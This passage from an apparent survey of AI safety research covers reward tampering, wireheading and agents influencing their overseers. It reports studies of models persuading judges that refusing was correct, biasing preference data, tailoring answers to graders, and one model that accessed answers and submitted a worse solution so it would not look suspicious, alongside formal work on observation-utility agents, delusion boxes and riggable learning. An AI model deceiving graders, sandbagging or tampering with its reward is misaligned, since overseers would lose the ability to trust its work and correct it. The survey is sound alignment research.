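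Judges that gave a score straight away were easy to exploit. They gave the models in training higher and higher scores, while the scores from the large model began to fall. With judges that reasoned before scoring, the large model's scores rose too, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that a model based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to decline requests and persuade the judge that declining was correct. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative writing part of a popular benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the model beat the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

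The judging instructions already included a rule against responses written to extract high scores. The two kinds of judge had agreed with the large model about equally often on a fixed set of examples, so this ordinary test was a poor guide to how they would perform in training. The success against GPT-4.1 is perhaps more worrying for oversight, because it means a second rater may share the first one's blind spots. The model influenced the verdicts of rating programs, whose standards stayed the same. A habit is enough to explain this, since the model used much the same strategy on many requests.

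### Biasing the preference data

A model can also affect its own training without misleading any rater. In RLHF, people often compare responses from the model being trained, and each comparison records which response someone preferred but not why. Hahm and colleagues studied what happens when a model's good responses share a feature unrelated to their quality.

Hahm and colleagues first trained a model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer certain prompts with both good responses that mentioned AI and poor ones that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, standing in for human annotators. When two responses had similar content, it ranked the one that didn't mention AI higher 79.4% of the time. But the better responses usually did mention AI, so in 41.21% of the resulting comparisons the winner mentioned it and the loser didn't, while the reverse happened in only 0.12%.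 When people did the ranking, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's comparisons learned to reward the keyword itself. In 76.9% of new pairs of otherwise similar responses, it gave the higher score to the one that mentioned AI. Further training with this reward model raised the share of responses mentioning AI from 19.4% to 100%. Hahm and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and an interest in self-preservation. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made each bias more common.

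The comparisons could also pass the bias on to models that had never linked the keyword to quality. Training on them raised the share of responses mentioning AI from 10.0% to 21.4% in one such model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another. Even four independent reward models that disliked the keyword still picked more responses containing it, because those responses were better. The effect disappeared when responses with and without the keyword were about equally good. Repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons eventually suppressed the bias, but it also slowed the improvement in quality.

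The model influenced the preference data without changing the standards of GPT-4.1 or the human annotators, and each of their verdicts may have been reasonable. Hahm and colleagues built in the link between quality and bias, so the experiment shows that a model can influence its training this way, but can't show that a model planned to. They leave open whether ordinary training ever produces such a link by itself. In principle, a model disposed to preserve its current aims could exert the same influence by doing its best work only when the work also served those aims.

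### Signs of a plan

Højmark and colleagues come closest to distinguishing habits from plans, because their method, described earlier, changes what a model believes about its grader. They also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. These models shifted their behaviour toward the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. So training a model to cheat in one particular way can make it generally more responsive to what it thinks graders want.

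Telling a model in its prompt what the grader wants is less informative. Some models recognized this as a test, and one chose the user's preference over the grader's, reasoning that graders would reward it for siding with users. Reading a model's reasoning also isn't enough to detect reward-seeking. In tests designed to reveal it, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of cases but wrote about the grader in only 30–32%.

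Behaviour can be even harder to interpret without any written reasoning. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) placed language models in simple grid worlds without telling them the goal. In one, the agent should water tomatoes but receives reward for tomatoes that look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 points on this reward and 3.41 on a hidden measure of real success. This is consistent with tampering with the agent's observations, but a model that doesn't know the goal may not know that it is cheating. In another grid world, a version of Qwen3 seemed willing to let itself be shut down, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an item to collect. Neither task involved a human rater.

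The strongest sign of a plan comes from a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Højmark and colleagues cite two of Anthropic's. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their answers to it. In the case of Claude Mythos, a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." It predicted what a checker would believe and acted to prevent that belief, which goes well beyond a polished style. But this is a single incident, and the model was hiding what it had done, not trying to change the checker's standards.

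### How far people can be persuaded

A plan to change a human rater can succeed only if people can be persuaded. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows each group's effect on opinion, relative to an unrelated chat, and the AI's lead over that group.

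| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after studying the AI that had beaten them and still lost by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

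Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants were hardly any more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false. This is a problem for human oversight because a rater's job is largely to tell good claims from bad. One simple precaution would be to limit how much an AI can write to the person rating it. However, these participants weren't there to check claims, and a trained rater with time and tools might do better.

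Among participants whom the researchers contacted again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Such influence would therefore affect a rating given right after reading a response much more than a review done months later.

Persuasion was also much weaker in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people recruited to use a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (regular payments from the government to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject. Covert argument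 moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The covert chatbot had few openings to bring up the policy. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the policy mentioned. An AI seeking better ratings for its own work wouldn't have this problem, because the rater is already reading that work. But the lack of openings explains only part of the result. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who saw the covert remarks, and people whose conversations offered more openings weren't moved further. The covert remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words about the policy per conversation, compared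 with 212 in the open conversation. The comparison also somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas many of the covert remarks were weeks old when their effect was measured.

In both studies the researchers instructed the AI to persuade people, so the results show only how well it can persuade when told to. Neither study tested whether an AI tends to persuade people without being told to, or whether it can persuade them to rate its own work more highly.

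In Velez and colleagues' study, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, so even subtle persuasion may lower people's approval of a chatbot somewhat. The researchers also generated openly persuasive replies to messages that the covert chatbot had answered, and scored both sets with a reward model. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. If real raters would score the replies similarly, training on their ratings would favour covert persuasion over open persuasion, even though open persuasion changed people's views far more.

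## Judging plans by the present objective

An agent that predicts its future scores has a reason to change whatever produces them. If it instead scores possible futures with the objective it has when it chooses, replacing that objective won't raise the scores, because the new objective isn't used to calculate them. Scoring plans this way is the smallest step from an overseer in the world towards an internal approval model. It determines which version of the objective the agent uses, but doesn't ensure that version is a good one.

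### From self-rewriting programs to observation-utility agents

According to Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into reward function tampering, while designing programs that can rewrite all of their own code. Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a program that searches for proofs about its own possible rewrites, including rewrites of its utility function and of the proof search itself. It carries out a rewrite only after proving a "target theorem" of roughly this form:

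$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present program and go on searching}).$$

The machine's current utility function, $u$, appears on both sides of the comparison. Suppose a rewrite would replace $u$ with a function that gives every outcome the top score. The machine would then stop working towards its old goal, so the rewrite normally scores badly under $u$ and the machine rejects it. This safeguard also makes the machine reject any improvement whose value it can't prove.

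In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed observation-utility agents as an alternative to reinforcement learning. Such an agent applies a utility function directly to possible histories of its actions and observations, without predicting any reward. If the right function isn't known at the start, the agent can keep a pool of candidates and give each one a probability that depends on what it has observed.

Abram Demski explains the difference by picturing the utility function as a box that outputs a number for each situation. A reward-maximizer learns to predict the box's output and plans to make it high, so if it discovers that it can rebuild the box to output bigger numbers, it does. An observation-utility agent scores each imagined future with the current box. If one of those futures contains a rebuilt box that outputs enormous numbers, those numbers don't raise that future's score.

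Demski compares this to the distinction between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who says that Paris has many bridges uses the word "Paris" to talk about a city, while someone who says that "Paris" has five letters mentions the word itself. The reward-maximizer pursues high output from "the function in the box", a description that a substitute function would also fit, whereas the observation-utility agent pursues outcomes that the original function rates highly.

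### One subscript

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call the same idea in reinforcement learning *current-reward-function optimization*. At time $k$, a standard agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

where $m$ is the last time step. Each later reward function $\Theta_t$ scores the state that arrives with it. The redesigned agent maximizes the expected value of

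$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k),$$

so the present function scores every future state. The agent can't alter $\Theta_k$, which was already in force when it chose its action.

In the grid world with one diamond and two rocks, the reward function starts out wrong, with −1 for the diamond and +1 for each rock. The two formulas score the agent's main options as follows, once everything is in place:

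| Plan | Reward per step by the function then in force | Reward per step by the present function |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, collect the diamond | 1 | −1 |
| Avoid the user, collect both rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Avoid the user, flip the diamond value, collect everything | 3 | 1 |

The diamond still subtracts a point under the present function, so the plan the standard agent prefers is worth only 1, and the redesigned agent has no reason to touch the tile. It also has no reason to do the intended task. Of these three plans, it prefers to avoid the user and collect rocks, because its present function is wrong and the method preserves the mistake.

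### What the agent expects of its later self

The table assumes that the agent's behaviour will change if its reward function does. This is realistic, since the agent uses its current reward function to choose each action. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for the diamond. Researchers call such behaviour *time-inconsistent*, and an agent can take it into account when planning or ignore it.

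An agent that takes it into account is *TI-considering*, in Everitt, Hutter and colleagues' terms. It foresees that after a visit to the user its later self will collect the diamond, which its present function scores at −1. It therefore keeps away from the user and gathers rocks. The diagram for this agent contains the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3,$$

in which the first reward function determines $R_3$. The agent cares about its next reward function, $\Theta_2$, only because that function will guide its next action. Under certain assumptions, its one instrumental goal for the reward function is to preserve it.

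*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can change themselves in any way at any time. In one example, a chess-playing agent that sends its moves through a text interface finds a command that sets its utility to 1 in every situation. If the agent maximizes the scores that its later utility functions will give, it should use the command. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, this gives a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent then only has to make sure that nobody restores the old function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the prospect of tampering later would by itself give a reward-maximizer reasons to protect itself and deceive people beforehand.

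A chess agent that judges plans by its present utility function and foresees the effects of the command will not use it, because its later self would no longer try to win. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that such an agent will keep its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues dropped this condition and proved that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily will only make changes that are harmless as judged by its original function.

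The designers may not want the agent to judge plans by its present utility function. If they wrote that function badly, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned more, the agent has a reason to make itself stop learning. It may also stop exploring, since trying things out often lowers its expected utility.

A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as though its present reward function will guide all its later actions, even though that function may change. It therefore expects that meeting the user will have no effect on what it does next. A wall blocks the direct way to the rocks, and the shortest remaining route crosses the user's tile, so the agent takes that route. The user corrects its reward function as it passes, and it gathers the diamond instead. The diagram for its objective contains no path from $\Theta_2$ to any reward, so the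 agent has no instrumental goal to influence its later reward functions.

The good result depended partly on the layout of the grid. A TI-ignoring agent neither resists nor seeks correction. If the user had stood in a far corner, the agent would have gathered the rocks without ever learning that it should collect the diamond. Designers who use this variant must make sure corrections reach the agent.

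Such an agent also has no reason to protect itself from harmful changes. Everitt, Filan and colleagues show that it gives a plan the same score with or without a self-modification, so it may make a damaging one by accident. For example, a Mars rover might drive into a rock and wreck its own computer because it planned as if the computer would keep working.

The 2016 paper concluded that agents should foresee the effects of modifying themselves, which favours the TI-considering design. However, it measured an agent's performance by its original utility function, so accepting a correction to that function counted as a loss. The later work of Everitt, Hutter and colleagues leaves the choice open, since it depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. For an agent whose overseer expects to find mistakes, the TI-ignoring design seems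 better.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that two common learning algorithms differ in this respect: some versions of SARSA are naturally TI-considering, and Q-learning is naturally TI-ignoring. Both estimate how much reward will follow each action. SARSA bases its estimates on the action the agent actually takes next, even if something has interfered with that action, whereas Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action.

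### Privacy and two other assumptions

These results hold only if certain arrows are absent from the diagram. The reward function must be *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This fails if others can read the function and respond to it. For instance, an agent might adopt a more cooperative reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

Privacy is especially doubtful when the reward function consists of a person's standards, because people act on their standards in many ways besides rating an agent. Suppose an assistant's present objective is to keep a project going. It may gain from making its manager more enthusiastic about the project, since the manager will then find more money for it. The assistant would then have a reason to change the manager's standards even if it ignored every later rating from the manager.

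Rewards must also be *state-based*, meaning that the present reward function scores future states regardless of which reward function the agent has by then. A well-meaning designer might break this assumption by adding a bonus for each correction the agent accepts. The agent could then earn more reward by making mistakes for the user to correct.

Finally, the reward function must be *uninformative* about how the world works. If the user's reaction to a changed reward function would reveal something useful, a TI-considering agent might change the function just to see what the user does. TI-ignoring agents don't need this assumption, as long as they also assume that their later selves won't look at later reward functions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues accept that many real settings won't fully meet all three assumptions, and suggest judging case by case how much this matters.

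### Why location gives no protection

Like an internal approval model, the present objective is a file that the agent may be able to overwrite. Its only protection from the agent is that the agent uses it to judge plans, including any plan to overwrite it.

An agent has a motive to tamper with its reward program if it plans to maximize the program's later output, but not if it scores every imagined future with the version now in force. This is true whether the program runs on the agent's own chip or on a distant server. Africa and Ting instead argue that preventing wireheading requires designs in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. Current-reward-function optimization may leave the agent with control but removes a reason to use it. It therefore doesn't protect against accidents or outsiders, and Hibbard acknowledges that an agent may make mistakes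 or fail to stop other agents from corrupting it.

### A sound objective with false evidence

An agent can leave its objective unchanged and still feed it false observations. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this with a *delusion box*, an imaginary device that all of the agent's observations pass through and that the agent can program to replace them with any others.

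Let $P$ be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of such a box, and let $\bar{r}$ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. The maximum reward is 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$ per step, while doing without it is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$. A reward-maximizer will therefore use the box once

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent needs to be about 67% confident that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it needs to be about 91% confident. Exploration can bring $P$ as close to 1 as the agent needs, so even a well-rewarded agent eventually uses the box. Ring and Orseau argue that agents that seek correct predictions or pursue a goal defined by their observations will use it too. Of the four types they consider, only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because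 it learns nothing from observations it made up.

Judging plans by the present objective doesn't stop an agent from manipulating its observations if that objective scores observations. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would also use the delusion box. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski imagines training a classifier on examples of successful bridge-building and using it to guide an agent. An observation-utility agent that applied this classifier to its camera images could get a high score by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera.

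Everitt, Hutter and colleagues add input tampering to another version of the grid world. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and stepping on a certain tile adds a fake diamond to its view, as if it had taped a small picture to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. The path responsible for this behavior runs from the action through $\Theta^O$, the relationship between the world and the observations, to the reward.

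If an agent shares sensors with its reward function, tampering with them deprives the agent of information it may need. When the reward function has its own sensors, the agent can tamper with those without losing that information. An overseer who sees only the agent's report is like a reward function with separate sensors, because the agent can mislead the overseer while keeping an accurate view of the facts itself.

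#### Rewards based on the whole history

One remedy is to let the reward depend on everything the agent has seen and done, not just its latest observation. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, some reward function rewards the agent only as long as it has followed that policy. In the version of the grid world with fake diamonds, such a function could reward the agent only if it takes one step up, then steps to the right and then stops.

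This proves that a solution exists, but it is hardly practical, since a designer who knew the right policy could program the agent to follow it. A useful reward function would reward success however the agent achieved it, but such a function is hard to build when the agent can influence the evidence of success.

#### Rewards based on the agent's beliefs

Hibbard's remedy is to score what the agent believes about the world. His example is his concern for his dogs, which are out of sight but, he believes, resting in the kitchen. He judges their well-being by his mental model of them, not by what he currently sees. Watching a film changes what he sees but not his beliefs about the dogs, because he knows the film is make-believe.

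The agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then calculates the utility of that history as

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z),$$

where $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, including features of the world that the agent can't observe directly. In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can observe a variable that takes a new random value, true or false, every four steps, and it earns 1 point whenever its previous action matches the variable. If the agent watches the variable, it can predict three steps in four with certainty and has to guess the other, so it averages $(3 \times 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. If it replaces its observations with invented ones, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. It therefore leaves its observations alone.

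*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper by Everitt and Hutter, makes a similar comparison with chess. A reward-maximizing chess agent would try to make its sensors report the maximum reward. A utility agent would instead try to reach a winning position on the board, because the quantity it maximizes doesn't include the reward signal.

Hibbard demonstrates his method on two small examples and doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents. His explanation depends on the agent needing new information. In a fully predictable environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model gains nothing from continuing to observe, so it has no such reason to keep its observations accurate. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. A goal such as keeping a particular person healthy works only if the agent's model develops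 something that matches that person and their health.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues add that the reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can earn reward by getting into belief states that the function misinterprets. Suppose the agent's model encodes 90% confidence in one state of the world as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering agent may want to prevent changes to its model for this reason. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its later models, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

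The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it is making progress. In the grid world, the agent starts with a clear view and can remove the fake diamonds again, so tracking the real ones helps a model predict the agent's observations. If no observation ever showed the difference between real and fake diamonds, the model could leave it out, and a reward function based on the model couldn't detect it.

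Hibbard answers the objection that his agents need an accurate model by arguing, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, that agents without one would fail in much simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is a fair point about general competence, but a model can be accurate about nearly everything and still contain one error that the agent could exploit for a high score.

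Demski describes a problem that remains even if the agent's model of the world is accurate. Suppose people label examples of bridge-building, and the agent learns a classifier that applies to its model of the world instead of its camera images. It would now reject the video trick because no bridge gets built. But the classifier might learn that "building a bridge" means being one of the situations people labelled that way in training. This definition fits the labels at least as well as the intended one, and no further example can refute it, because people can't label the same example both positive and negative. Demski suggests asking people to classify imaginary worlds in which nobody is labelling anything. That would require the agent to explain its model in terms people understand, which is itself a difficult problem.

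### The easy problem and the hard one

Demski calls stopping an agent from editing its utility function the *easy problem of wireheading*. Observation-utility agents solve it because they use their current utility function to judge any plan to replace it. The *hard problem* arises when nobody can supply such a function and the agent is meant to satisfy a person instead. The designer then has to define a measure of how much the person likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever is measured.

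The assistant with two possible reports shows why judging plans by the present objective isn't enough. If its present objective is to have its overseer record a high rating next week, it still sends the pressuring report, without changing its objective or planning to. In the grid world's notation, the overseer's future opinion is part of the state $S_t$, and the objective rewards changing the state.

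If the overseer's present standards were the reward function $\Theta_k$, the assistant would send the honest report. But nobody can write those standards down as a program, so the assistant has to estimate them from what the overseer says and does, and it can influence both. Dewey's pool of candidate functions lets the agent represent its uncertainty about the standards, but it doesn't specify what should count as evidence about them. Approval-directed agents are an attempt to return to the easier problem, where the function for judging plans is already given, by using the person's own judgement as that function.

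Demski divides the delusion box problem in a similar way. An agent that scores its model of the world can recognize an ordinary delusion box, which is the easy part. But no agent has a perfect model, so the hard part is making the agent avoid delusions that its model can't represent.

Even an agent with a fixed utility function can face the hard problem if the function is too difficult to calculate. Demski imagines an AI that should do whatever an ideal society would decide after long deliberation. The AI can't simulate the society, so it has to estimate the decision. Suppose it concludes that the society would build a simulation of the real world containing an exact copy of the AI, and that the copy could break out and control the society's decisions. Because the AI and its copy make the same choices, the AI could choose to take control of the deliberation and make its own goal easy to satisfy.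 Demski suggests that the AI should ignore any influence its actions have on its estimate of its utility function, and act as if it could influence only the real world. A TI-ignoring agent treats its later reward functions in much the same way.

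## Learning from an overseer without steering the lesson

An agent that judges plans by its current objective may have no reason to edit that objective, but it may still have a reason to influence the evidence it learns the objective from. People also need to be able to correct what the agent has learned, and each correction gives the agent another chance to influence what it learns.

### Motivated value selection

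Learning values differs from learning facts because the agent's existing values can affect how it learns the rest. Armstrong (2015) named this problem in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. An agent that learns by asking questions could choose whom to ask, wait until that person is tired, or phrase the question to get the answer it prefers. An agent that generalizes from examples could present the ones that lead to the rule it wants. For instance, people react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person and to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar.

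Armstrong's main example comes from a comedy sketch. An agent gives equal probability to two theories of what it should do: bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 point if the corresponding theory is right. Without further guidance, it will cause the three deaths, because they have an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points and the cake has an expected value of 0.5.

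If the agent can ask its programmer first but judges the consequences by its present values, it won't ask. If the answer is "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If the answer is "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 it gets by not asking. This is the familiar reason for an agent to protect its present goal. The agent can avoid this mistake by judging each outcome by the values it will have learned in that outcome. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

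The improved agent still fails if it can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking would lead to one cake, worth 1, while not asking would leave its values evenly split and still be worth 1.5, so it avoids asking. If cakes were the easier option, it would give up some utility to ask.

Armstrong's remedy is *conservation of expected ethics*. Let $C(u)$ mean that $u$ is the correct utility function. For every $u$ and every action $a$, the agent's beliefs should satisfy

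$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid a)\big] = P(C(u)).$$

An agent may take an action that changes its mind about what to value, but it must not expect the change to go in any particular direction. Rational beliefs about facts already work this way, since someone who is certain what tomorrow's test will show should believe it today. If the agent knows the programmer will say "cake", it must value cake now, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

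An agent can meet this condition and still steer what it learns. Suppose it can make either three of one thing or one of the other, but won't find out which is easier until just before it acts. It gives each of the two theories a 50% chance, so it expects 1.5 points from making three of the easier thing. A reliable source offers to tell it whether the harder option is the right one, and the agent expects the source to say yes. It would then make one of the right thing, for 1 point, so it avoids the source. The probabilities would stay at 50% whether or not it asked, so the agent still satisfies the equation. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on any fact, such as which option is easier. He doesn't know how to build a general agent that meets this requirement, and suspects it may be too strict to be useful.

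He also offers a cruder method that makes an agent indifferent to changes in its values. When designers replace utility function $u$ with $v$, they add a constant that makes up the difference, so that the agent now maximizes

$$v - \mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{switch}] + \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{no switch}].$$

If the agent expected 10 points under $u$ and expects 4 under $v$, it receives 6 extra points, so it has no reason to resist or cause the switch. But it also has no reason to seek guidance or to maintain the mechanism that lets people change its values. And because it ignores its future values, it will sacrifice any amount of what it may value later for a tiny gain in what it values now.

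### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define these problems for agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. A learning process is a rule that gives each possible reward function a probability after any complete history of actions and observations. It is *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change the average reward function it should expect to learn, and otherwise *unriggable*. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the history merely helps the agent discover:

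$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

Here $h$ is the history and $\mu$ is an environment the agent might be in. The agent's actions can affect which facts it discovers, but not which reward function goes with those facts.

A child might ask one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treat the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal and is worth 10 points if the child should be a banker, while medicine is worth 1 point if the child should be a doctor. The same learning rule can be safe or unsafe, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

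| What the child believes | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but could say either career | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently | May change the answer, but not in a predictable direction | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Settles the answer | Riggable |

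In the last case the child asks the mother and gets 10 points instead of 1. Now suppose the child loses 1 point for asking her, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. But asking the father would score higher for either career: 10 instead of 9 if the child should be a banker, and 1 instead of 0 if the child should be a doctor. The child accepts a guaranteed loss under both reward functions in order to be scored by the one that gives more points. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the agent do it.

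Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as White or Black, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Rewarding a White win and rewarding a Black win each still have a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule. As with the source that reveals whether the harder option is right, the probability of each goal stays the same, but the goal's connection to other facts changes, in this case to which side the agent plays.

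Uninfluenceable learning rules out this kind of steering, but it doesn't ensure that the agent learns a sensible goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, given a rich enough set of possible environments, one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same optimal behaviour as any unriggable one. The constructed process may use very strange reward functions. In the example of the child with two independent parents, one such function is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. Designers still have to choose the right facts for the agent to learn about.

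### Treating feedback as evidence about a hidden goal

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call one way of making learning uninfluenceable *direct learning*. The agent assumes that the intended reward function $\Theta_*$ is fixed but hidden. It starts with a probability for each possible $\Theta_*$ and a model of what feedback people would give under each one. When it receives feedback, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, but it doesn't value a favorable rating in itself. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward according to $\Theta_*$.

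For example, an assistant might think its manager is equally likely to want a project to continue or to stop. It earns 1 point for doing what the manager wants and 0 otherwise, so its expected score from guessing is 0.5. If it asks neutrally whether to continue, the manager gives the true answer 90% of the time. A "yes" then means there is a 90% chance that the manager wants the project to continue, and asking raises the assistant's expected score to 0.9. If it pressures the manager to say "yes", they do so 95% of the time, whatever they want. An assistant that understands this learns nothing from a pressured "yes", so its expected score stays at 0.5. It would therefore rather ask neutrally, even though pressure is more likely to get approval.

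*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, extends this to a human and a robot who share a reward function that only the human knows. Researchers now often call this an *assistance game*. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains, the human may choose actions partly to teach the robot, and the robot should interpret them with that in mind. Designers don't have to program the teaching or the question-asking separately, since both can emerge as good strategies.

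*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant tries to install some software and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 point if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. An assistant that shares the human's goal therefore turns logging on, even though the log can reveal its own failure. Training an assistant to get good ratings can instead reward it for hiding error messages.

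Finding good strategies for these games is hard because the robot must plan over everything it might come to believe about the human. Earlier studies mostly used small worlds with around ten or fewer possible goals, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about $10^{400}$. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a human and an assistant to learn near-optimal strategies over repeated interactions. This progress mainly makes good strategies easier to compute, and an assistant with a poor model of how people behave could still compute the wrong one.

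#### Using reward as evidence

An agent can also treat its reward as evidence about a hidden utility function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* develops this idea but proves that it doesn't prevent wireheading by itself. If the agent takes a reward of $r$ in some state as evidence that the state is worth $r$, it values every action as an ordinary reward-maximizer does, so it can still gain by giving itself false evidence that its goal is easy to satisfy.

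Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent's actions. For any state it might reach, the agent predicts its reward once from what it knows about how rewards arrive and once from its beliefs about the hidden utility function. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree. Consider a chess agent that doesn't yet know which positions are good and can receive a reward of −1, 0 or 1. Based on its beliefs about utility, the probability of a reward of 1 is about one third. If it has rigged its sensor to always report 1, the probability based on how rewards arrive is close to 100%. The two predictions disagree, so the agent may not rig the sensor, even though nobody has told it that this counts as tampering.

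Every action that passes this test satisfies Armstrong's first conservation condition. The value of such an action $a$ reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} P(s \mid a)\, P(u)\, u(s),$$

where $s$ is the resulting state. The reward no longer appears, so the agent can't gain by manipulating it, but it can still learn from the reward it actually receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge: the decision to look shouldn't change anyone's beliefs about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Their analysis covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires initial beliefs about utility that match the rewards the agent would receive without tampering, and they leave open how to specify these reliably.

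### Using the feedback a safe policy would have received

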